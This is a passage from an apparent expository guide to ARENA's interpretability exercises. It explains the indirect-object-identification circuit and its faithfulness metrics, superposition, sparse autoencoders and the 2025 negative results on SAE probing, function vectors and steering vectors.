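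Wang and colleagues also used ordinary activation patching to find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on. They replaced these four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which the subject's name, its position or both had changed. The results fit a simple sum:

$$LD \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the signal gives the original position of the first "John" and −1 if it gives the other name's position. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, −1 for the other name and 0 for a random one. Reversing both signals by changing four heads moved the measured difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one.

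The circuit leaves out the MLPs, which the model also needs. When Wang and colleagues removed all of them except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1.

The circuit is now so well known that AI models can recite parts of it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main classes of heads, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. Learners who ask a chatbot for a hint may therefore see the result before they run the experiment.

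### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when only the heads in circuit $C$ work normally and every other head outputs its average over sentences with three different names and the same template. $F(M)$ is the average logit difference for the whole model.

The first test, faithfulness, checks whether the circuit performs about as well as the model:

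$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 3.56 - 3.10 = 0.46$$

The circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. But if a model has two redundant mechanisms, a circuit with only one of them can pass this test. The second test, completeness, therefore removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the model, and checks that they still perform similarly:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

This gap should be small for every choice of $K$. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

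The third test, minimality, checks that the circuit has no unnecessary heads. For every head $v$ there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

With the three induction heads other than 5.5 removed, the circuit's logit difference is 2.12. Removing 5.5 too lowers it to 0.97, a change equal to 32% of the full model's logit difference. For backup head 11.9, the best set found gives a change of only about 1%.

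The result that ARENA's exercises rebuild is the paper's bar chart of these minimality scores. (McDougall's post credits the paper to Conmy, who is its third author.)

Faithfulness is the easiest test to misread, because leaving out heads that lower the score can make up for leaving out heads that raise it. Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative name movers. Its gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but removing random sets of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete.

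### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The backup heads began copying the right name, and the negative name movers lowered its logit by less. Nobody designed this redundancy, and Wang and colleagues guess that it comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of what a removed component had contributed. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. They consider this manageable because the remaining effect is usually large enough to notice.

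Path patching to the final stream mostly avoids the problem because it freezes the backup heads along with all the others, but this also means it can't show how they respond. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing the name movers and then repeating the path patching.

### Choosing the corrupted prompt and the metric

Patching can only detect information that differs between the two prompts. The corrupted prompt above changes both the right name and its position. If the corrupted prompt were instead "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave a bag to", the right answer would change to "John" but would still be the first name in the sentence. The position signal would be the same in both runs, so patching could not detect it.

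The S-inhibition heads would look much less important if only the name signal were reversed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this lowered the logit difference to 1.77, while reversing both signals lowered it to −3.16. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest changing as little as possible when looking for a circuit, to narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm the circuit, they suggest varying everything it should respond to.

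They generally trust the logit difference more than other metrics, but it can be misleading when a patch breaks the model and makes both names equally likely. In the example with logit differences of 4 and −4, such a patch gives a difference of 0 and a score of 0.5, as if it had restored half the behavior. Looking at the two logits separately helps to catch this.

Probabilities exaggerate some effects and hide others. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 0.2% to 1.5%, or from 27% to 73%, depending on the other logits. Accuracy is worse for exploring, because it credits only the component that happens to push the right answer into first place.

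### How much the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that the circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The 87% score comes from replacing whole heads with averages, except at the positions where the circuit uses them. Replacing individual connections instead gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% when they kept the circuit's token positions. Scores tended to be lower when they used activations from single three-name sentences instead of averages, or when they ignored token positions.

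The circuit's score even depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.4. Averaging first gives 1.7/2.05, or 83%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 400%, which average to 238%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and they worried that the circuit matched the model on average but not in many individual cases.

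Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this variation between prompts is largely harmless. They found extreme scores even when they built a separate circuit for each prompt. The worst scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's effect was close to zero, as in the 400% case above. On those prompts, a small absolute error becomes a huge percentage.

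This deals well with the outliers, but it doesn't explain why different ablation methods give different scores. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of method partly determines what is being tested. Setting activations to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the heads that supply it. Replacing activations with averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so it tests only how the model chooses between names. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researcher reports the ablation method used.

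### Errors and new kinds of prompts

In one test, Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should make it fail more often. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the object to her, and the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Mentioning John again instead lowered it to 0.4%. They admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but the result is what their explanation predicts.

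The circuit is much worse at explaining the model's ordinary mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared the circuit's answers with the model's on individual prompts, replacing the other heads with averages. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The comparison considered only two possible answers, so the circuit usually gave the right name when the model didn't. Circuits found by automated methods had a similar problem, even when those methods aimed to match the model's full output instead of the right answer.

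The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers in which the two names' logits were equally close. They controlled for closeness because errors tend to occur when the logits are similar, and small differences could then easily change the answer. They also restored 63 combinations of head and position that the original circuit leaves out. On new prompts, this raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.4 percentage points. Similar random additions reached at most 41.3% agreement on errors.

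Some of the restored heads carried information about the object being given. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with the corresponding information for "snack", the circuit went back to picking the right name on 107 of the 137 newly explained errors. So the object can affect which name the model picks, which the three-step procedure doesn't account for. GPT-2 Small makes such errors on fewer than 1% of these prompts, so the original circuit is still a good account of how it usually succeeds.

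The task may also have more than one circuit. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the indirect object or the subject came first. Name mover 9.9 appears in both groups but receives different signals. When the indirect object comes second, several earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, whereas the signals are more general cues about sentence structure when it comes first. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. The grouping itself may help explain why Miller and colleagues found the original circuit consistently more faithful when the subject came first.

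Wu and colleagues also found that different templates activate different circuits, on this task and two others. They conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a whole task, since people can phrase the task in endless ways. Training models with fewer nonzero weights didn't clearly solve this.

But two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models on a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but most worked about as well on the other groups of words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small models to use two different rules and confirmed that their method could distinguish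 them.

This weakens the case for treating every new set of connections as a new mechanism. It doesn't settle the question for IOI, because Bayat Makou and colleagues varied how common the words were but kept the sentence structure the same. Franco and colleagues' evidence is also stronger than a count of shared connections, because they found that the same head receives different information.

Some of the instability comes from the discovery method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the importance of components varies from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 Small on IOI, even when researchers measure each effect exactly instead of estimating it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a way to find circuits with stability guarantees. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of repeating the search several times and keeping only the connections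 that appear in most runs.

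## Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The circuit for indirect object identification doesn't explain what the MLPs do. Studying an MLP by checking which texts activate each of its neurons (the single numbers in its hidden layer) often fails, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

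A single neuron can respond to several features, which are properties of the input, such as being written in Korean. One explanation is superposition, in which features have to share a model's dimensions. ARENA's two sets of exercises on this topic start with a model small enough to draw, then turn to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are meant to separate the features again.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on made-up features. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

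$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Vectors are columns here, and column $W_i$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$. The loss weights each feature's error by its importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In a comment under *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders*, McDougall explains importance as how much a feature lowers the loss when it is present, which can be independent of how often it is present. His example is a feature that recognizes code for the web framework Django. It is rarely active, but when it is strongly active, "django" is very often the right next token.

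In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a model 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the model represented the five most important at right angles to one another and did not represent the rest. As features became rarer, it began to store extra ones, starting with the less important. At first it stored them in antipodal pairs, where two features point in opposite directions, and later it used other arrangements. A model without the ReLU represented only the top five, however rare the features were.

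The simplest case, two equally important features in one dimension, shows why rarity matters. Suppose the model uses $W = [1, -1]$ and no bias. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then $h = 0.8$ and $W^T h = (0.8, -0.8)$. The ReLU removes the negative number, so the answer is exactly right. If the features are active at 0.8 and 0.5, then $h = 0.3$ and the model outputs (0.3, 0), which is wrong on both. The alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and always guess the average value of the second. If each feature is active with probability $p = 1 - S$, the expected losses are

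$$L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{p^2}{3}, \qquad L_{\text{drop}} = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

When both features are always active, the pair's loss is 0.333, while dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.083. When each is active 5% of the time, the pair's loss is 0.0008, while dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.016, about 19 times as much. The two losses are equal at $p = 4/7$, where the better solution changes abruptly. Elhage and colleagues found similarly sharp boundaries in trained models when they varied how rare both features were and how important the second was.

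### Feature dimensionality

To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

$\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. The numerator is the squared length of the feature's vector, which is close to 1 if the model represents the feature and close to 0 if it does not. The denominator is the sum of the squared dot products of $\hat{W}_i$ with every feature's vector, including $W_i$ itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and each feature in an antipodal pair scores $1/(1+1) = 0.5$.

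Now take five unit vectors in two dimensions, arranged as a regular pentagon. Each vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, $\cos 72° = 0.309$ with its two neighbors and $\cos 144° = -0.809$ with the other two. The squares are 1, 0.095 and 0.655, so

$$D = \frac{1}{1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655)} = \frac{1}{2.5} = 0.4$$

The five values add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that this holds whenever the features are packed efficiently. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at particular fractions of a dimension: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (cubes with one face twisted). They thought this pattern looked almost too elegant, and that there was a good chance it was partly specific to the toy model.

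In the pentagon, when one feature is active at 1, the model also computes 0.31 for each neighbor, and the ReLU doesn't remove these values because they are positive. A negative bias can remove them, but it also lowers the output for the active feature. Trained models balance these two effects with a slightly negative bias and slightly longer vectors.

Learners who try this can expect some runs to fail. Training was much harder with two dimensions than with three, and Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model several times and keep the version with the lowest loss. A lopsided pentagon may therefore come from an unlucky run rather than a bug.

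### The sparse autoencoder

Someone studying a real model can record the activation $h$ but knows neither the features $x$ nor their directions $W$. Finding both is called dictionary learning, and researchers in neuroscience and signal processing worked on it long before language models. Conventional methods usually run a new search for every activation, which does not scale to modern language models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single layer of weights. Bricken and colleagues applied the idea to a language model at about the same time as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024).

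The encoder turns an activation into a longer list of latents $f$, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one latent. Training minimizes the average of

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the total activation of the latents, so training favors using few of them. A larger $\lambda$ makes the activations sparser but the reconstruction less accurate.

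Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every decoder column at 1. Otherwise, training could halve a latent's activation and double the length of its decoder column, which would halve that latent's sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction.

The L1 penalty also weakens the reconstruction, even when a latent points in exactly the right direction. Suppose an activation consists of one feature with strength $a$, and such a latent has value $f$. The loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the latent's value is 0.9 instead of 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) traces this to an objective that ties whether a latent activates to how strongly it activates.

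### Dead latents and resampling

During training, some latents stop activating on any input. Such a latent outputs zero, and the slope of a ReLU is also zero for negative inputs, so the latent's weights receive no gradient. The latent stays dead, which leaves the autoencoder with fewer working latents than it appears to have.

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling them:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every latent that has not activated in the last 12,500 steps.
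2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on a random set of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each input a probability of selection proportional to its squared loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw one input, rescale it to length 1 and use it as the latent's new decoder direction.
5. Point the encoder weights the same way, at 20% of the average length for living latents, and set the latent's encoder bias to zero.
6. Clear the optimizer's stored statistics for the weights that changed.

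Squaring the losses favors the inputs with the highest losses. With three inputs whose losses are 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are 7%, 29% and 64%. The new latent's small encoder weights make it activate weakly at first, so it disturbs the others less. The loss still jumps after each resampling, and resampling too often makes training diverge. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a newer alternative that trains dead latents on whatever the other latents fail to reconstruct.

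### Recovering features that are already known

ARENA learners first train autoencoders on the activations of a toy model that has learned five features. With resampling, every autoencoder in the exercise eventually finds all five.

This setting teaches well because the learner knows the true feature directions, which are stored in the toy model's $W$, and can compare each decoder column with them. If every feature has a latent with a cosine similarity near 1, the autoencoder has worked. A dead latent, or one that points halfway between two features, is visible on a plot. Bricken and colleagues found toy models crucial to their early progress for the same reason. For real language models, they never found a satisfactory measure of success and relied on a mix of reconstruction error, how often latents activate, and reading through examples.

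The pentagon can also show a problem that more training can't fix. If its directions are numbered 1 to 5 in order, adding directions 1 and 3 gives a vector of length 0.618 along direction 2. An activation with features 1 and 3 both fully active is therefore identical to one with only feature 2 active, at 0.618. The autoencoder will represent both cases with feature 2, since the penalty is then 0.618 instead of 2. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the general point that several sparse codes can represent the same activation equally well, even when the directions are fixed. In the toy model, the learner can look up $x$ and see the mistake.

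Other difficulties don't arise in a model this small. The learner knows how many latents to use, and every feature is a direction, because the model was built that way. McDougall also chose not to vary the features' importance in the autoencoder exercises. A pentagon has only 2.5 features per dimension, while autoencoders for language models commonly have 32 or more latents per dimension.

### Studying a language model's latents

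The longest part of the material covers pretrained autoencoders. Learners load them with SAELens, a software library, and run them alongside TransformerLens models. They also browse latents on the Neuronpedia website and rebuild the components of a latent's dashboard, the page that summarizes when the latent activates and what it does. They then practice ways of finding the latents relevant to indirect object identification, using autoencoders trained on attention outputs. Learners train autoencoders themselves later, with case studies that include the residual stream of Google's Gemma-2B and a model that plays Othello.

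Bricken and colleagues' work shows how much checking a single latent can require. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and mainly studied an autoencoder with 4,096 latents. One latent seemed to represent Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Arabic's share of tokens was 25% where the latent was barely active and 98% where strongly active, so looking only at the top examples would have made the latent seem more specific to Arabic than it was.

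The Arabic latent was also inactive on some Arabic text, including several cases of the prefix "al-", where another latent was active instead. Subtracting the Arabic latent from the activations made Arabic tokens less likely, as expected. No single neuron behaved like it, but an autoencoder trained on a second transformer, which differed only in its random starting weights, had a very similar latent (correlation 0.91).

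A dashboard with a clear label is weaker evidence than these tests. When Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 2 describe latents and predict their activations, latents from a transformer with random weights had a higher median score than those from the trained one. Many of the random transformer's latents responded to a single token, which is easy to describe but doesn't show what a model has learned.

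### Newer designs

Most later designs keep the decoder and change how the encoder decides which latents are active. A gated autoencoder calculates whether a latent is active separately from its strength, so the sparsity penalty doesn't have to shrink that strength. The other main designs apply different rules to the encoder's raw scores, and the table shows the effect of these rules on two made-up activations with four latents each.

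| Rule | Raw scores 2.0, 1.2, 0.3, −0.5 | Raw scores 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU: keep anything positive | 2.0, 1.2, 0.3, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| TopK: keep the 2 largest | 2.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK: keep the 4 largest across both | 2.0, 1.2, 0.3, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU: keep anything above a learned threshold, here 0.5 | 2.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK sets the number of active latents directly and needs no L1 penalty, but it uses the same number for every token, simple or complicated. BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the number vary between tokens.

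None of these rules prevents feature absorption. Suppose "mammal" and "pig" are perpendicular directions, and both features have strength 1 on the word "pig". Two separate latents add 2 to the L1 penalty. A single latent that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the activation equally well with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower when the "pig" latent also includes the "mammal" direction and the "mammal" latent is inactive on pigs, which means the "mammal" latent can't be relied on to detect every mammal.

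Matryoshka autoencoders are meant to reduce feature absorption. They have to reconstruct the activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that contain it. A "mammal" latent in the smallest group has to cover pigs too, because the "pig" latent may be only in a larger group.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared seven designs by training more than 200 autoencoders on two language models and scoring them on eight measures. One of these is the share of the language model's performance that survives when the reconstruction replaces the real activation:

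$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 8.0, the score is $(8.0 - 3.2)/(8.0 - 3.0)$, or 96%. This overstates the reconstruction's quality, because setting the activation to zero raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well.

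Other measures test whether latents are useful for particular tasks. In one, researchers edit latents to change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, and check that its answer for the language spoken there is still French. At typical sparsity levels, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight measures, although their reconstructions were slightly worse. Better reconstruction, which most earlier designs had aimed for, did not reliably come with better practical performance. Methods without autoencoders beat the autoencoders on several tasks.

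### A harder toy problem

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy problem closer to real conditions. Its 100-dimensional activations are built from 3,200 random feature directions, with 20 features active at a time on average, and each autoencoder has exactly as many latents as there are features.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which would normally look fairly good. But BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features (counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match), while TopK found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. So an autoencoder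 can reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them, which a learner who has only seen the five-feature exercise would not expect.

This problem is still simpler than a language model because its features are independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide a larger benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, whose features are correlated and hierarchical. They treat it as a minimum standard because a design that fails when features are directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model.

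Korznikov and colleagues also compared autoencoders trained on real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, with three versions in which some parts were frozen or constrained. The first kept its random decoder directions throughout training, and the second kept its random encoder directions. The third could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

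| Measure | Restricted versions | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, judged automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results show that the measures barely distinguish a normal autoencoder from a restricted one. They are less clear evidence against the autoencoders themselves. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was initially perpendicular to it. The third version, which came within about 6% of normal reconstruction, can therefore learn a good deal about the model's features.

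### The negative results of 2025

In 2025, a Google DeepMind team including Smith, Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Nanda tested whether autoencoders help with the practical task of detecting prompts that ask for something harmful. These include prompts with jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's safety training. The usual tool is a linear probe trained directly on the activations. The team expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder latents to generalize better to new kinds of prompts, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

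The training set had 4,046 prompts and the test set had 3,850, drawn from different datasets and with different jailbreaks. Both sets contained harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompts. Probes with a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost relevant information.

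*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) studied probing in other difficult conditions. Probes on latents occasionally performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the final results as "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post about the same project.

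Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, based on both their own experiment and other groups' results. Other groups had reported failures at removing knowledge from models and at steering them, and the few successes mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues still considered autoencoders useful for exploring puzzling behavior. In their own project, they had used latents to quickly discover that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with brackets.

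### The replies

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they use few concepts, which is not specifically a claim about autoencoders. Even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into human concepts, he argued, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalize better than an unrestricted one. A member of the team replied that the size of the gap still counted against autoencoders, because either the model doesn't use harmful intent as a concept or the autoencoder failed to find it.

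Both could be right, because they had hoped for different things from autoencoders. Marks had never expected a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts. He agreed with another member of the team, who compared autoencoders to clustering, a standard way of sorting unlabeled data into groups. The groups can suggest what to investigate, even if the model doesn't use them.

*Position* (2025) develops this into a general defense. In the failed tasks, researchers already knew which concept they wanted, so they could collect labeled examples and train a probe. The paper recommends autoencoders for finding concepts nobody has thought to look for, such as an unsuspected bias in a model's output. The discovery about brackets is an example of this, but a weaker one than it seems, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without autoencoders could expose such patterns about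 as well.

Marks put more weight on another use, removing an unwanted concept when no labeled data isolates it. He and his colleagues had a classifier that was supposed to identify people's professions from short biographies but also relied on gender. They reduced this bias by switching off latents that seemed to be about gender, without using any examples labeled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks took this as a sign that the task had been easier than he thought, and became less confident that the method would work on harder cases.

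## Which methods the chapter has added and dropped

ARENA kept its autoencoder exercises after these results, but split them in two and added sets on other methods. Most changes to the chapter have similarly added new sets or made older ones optional, and ARENA hasn't announced removing any interpretability set.

### The chapter since 2023

For the second run, in spring 2023, ARENA planned a nine-day chapter, with the last few days set aside for optional two-day projects such as the IOI exercises. O'Rourke and McDougall later reported that the chapter lasted eight days. They thought interpretability suited beginners because experiments give quick feedback and need little computing power or prior knowledge, but they wanted a more balanced course. They suspected that new researchers favored the topic partly because programs like ARENA had produced so much teaching material on it.

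They therefore planned to teach more uses for a model's internals besides explaining the model. In November 2023, ARENA told applicants to the third run that the new material would include steering and "discovering latent knowledge", or finding out, without labeled examples, what a model represents as true.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Nine days planned, ending with optional two-day projects |
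| November 2023 | Five days planned, with steering and latent knowledge added |
| Late 2023 | First exercises on sparse autoencoders |
| By 2024 | Function vectors set, which also teaches nnsight |
| February 2026 | New sets on linear probes, activation oracles and attribution graphs; autoencoder set split in two |
| June 2026 | First bootcamp to use the new sets |
| Summer 2026 | Topic list for the ninth run adds "Pragmatic Interpretability" and leaves out superposition |

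The older sets are still in use. BlueDot's course unit includes bracket classification, modular arithmetic and a model that plays Othello as optional exercises. *ARENA in 12 weeks*, an independent study guide that uses the current section numbers, assigns a week to sets 1.5.1, 1.5.2 and 1.5.4, which all cover models trained on small tasks.

### Models trained on one small task

In the bracket task, a model classifies a string of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has as many closing brackets as opening ones, and the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones at any point when counting from the left. "(()" breaks the first rule, and "())(" breaks only the second. Someone who knows both rules can look for the parts of the model that check each one.

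The modular arithmetic set goes further, because researchers have worked out nearly the whole algorithm. It follows *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. These models first memorize their training examples and start to get new examples right only much later in training, a delayed change known as grokking.

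The model ends up adding the way a clock does. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 and 5 become 270 and 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which points to the same place as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The model gets the combined angle from a trigonometric identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a logit roughly proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, summed over several frequencies $w$. The cosine peaks at 1 when $c$ is the right answer. One frequency would not be enough, because with 113 possible answers the closest wrong one would score 0.998. Different wrong answers score close to 1 at different frequencies, so only the right answer scores high at every frequency.

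Balcells (2024) replicated this work in *Grokking Modular Addition* as an optional track after a group had gone through most of ARENA's material, and found it harder than that material. McDougall also set monthly ARENA challenges on small models. These challenges inspired Bau Lab's similar series, *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which includes a model that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten.

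### Function vectors

In a few-shot prompt such as "hot:cold, big:small, old:", the examples lead a language model to give the opposite of "old". Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the activations that encode this task. Slides by Ben-Adeola (2024), which use ARENA's code, give an intuitive picture in which the activation at the last colon encodes that the token is a colon, that the task is to give an opposite, and that the next word is "new". Averaging the activation over many prompts with different words removes the particular answer but keeps the task.

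Todd and colleagues' method has five steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and compute each attention head's average output at the last token.
2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
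4. Repeat this for every head, over many prompts and tasks, and pick the heads with the largest average effect.
5. Add up those heads' averages for the task you want. The sum is the function vector.

If $\bar{a}_h$ is head $h$'s average output for the task, $\tilde{x}$ is a corrupted prompt and $y$ is the right answer, then

$$\text{effect}_h = p(y \mid \tilde{x},\ a_h \leftarrow \bar{a}_h) - p(y \mid \tilde{x}), \qquad v = \sum_{h \in \text{top heads}} \bar{a}_h$$

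Step 3 is activation patching that uses an average activation instead of a single clean one. To use the vector, the learner adds it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt with no examples, such as "fast:".

Todd and colleagues tested function vectors built from 10 of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Without examples, the model got 5.5% of answers right across six tasks. Adding the function vector raised this to 57.5%. Adding the average of the whole residual stream raised it only to 9.5%, so the choice of heads mattered a great deal.

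ARENA's exercises cover both versions. According to ARENA in 12 weeks, the core sections introduce nnsight, then hidden states that encode a task, then function vectors. They use GPT-J, which takes up about 12 gigabytes. The edit itself is short, as in this illustration, which is not from ARENA:

```python
with model.trace("fast:"):
    layer = model.transformer.h[9]
    layer.output[0][:, -1] += function_vector
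    logits = model.lm_head.output.save()
```

The indented lines describe what nnsight reads or changes during the run, and `save()` keeps a value after the run ends. A TransformerLens user would put the addition in a hook.

### Steering and its limits

In *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall writes that the set also makes connections with Alex Turner's work on steering GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. Turner and his colleagues could get a steering vector from only two prompts. To make text more loving, they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added a multiple of the difference during a later run:

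$$h' = h + c\,(h_{\text{Love}} - h_{\text{Hate}})$$

If $c$ is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. The vector contains every difference between the two prompts, which may include some the researcher didn't intend.

Function vectors and steering vectors suit different tasks. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) compared function vectors with in-context vectors, which come from activations on examples of a desired behavior. In-context vectors were better at changing the model's general behavior, while function vectors were better at tasks that need a precise answer. The performance of function vectors also varied widely across 36 models of different families and sizes.

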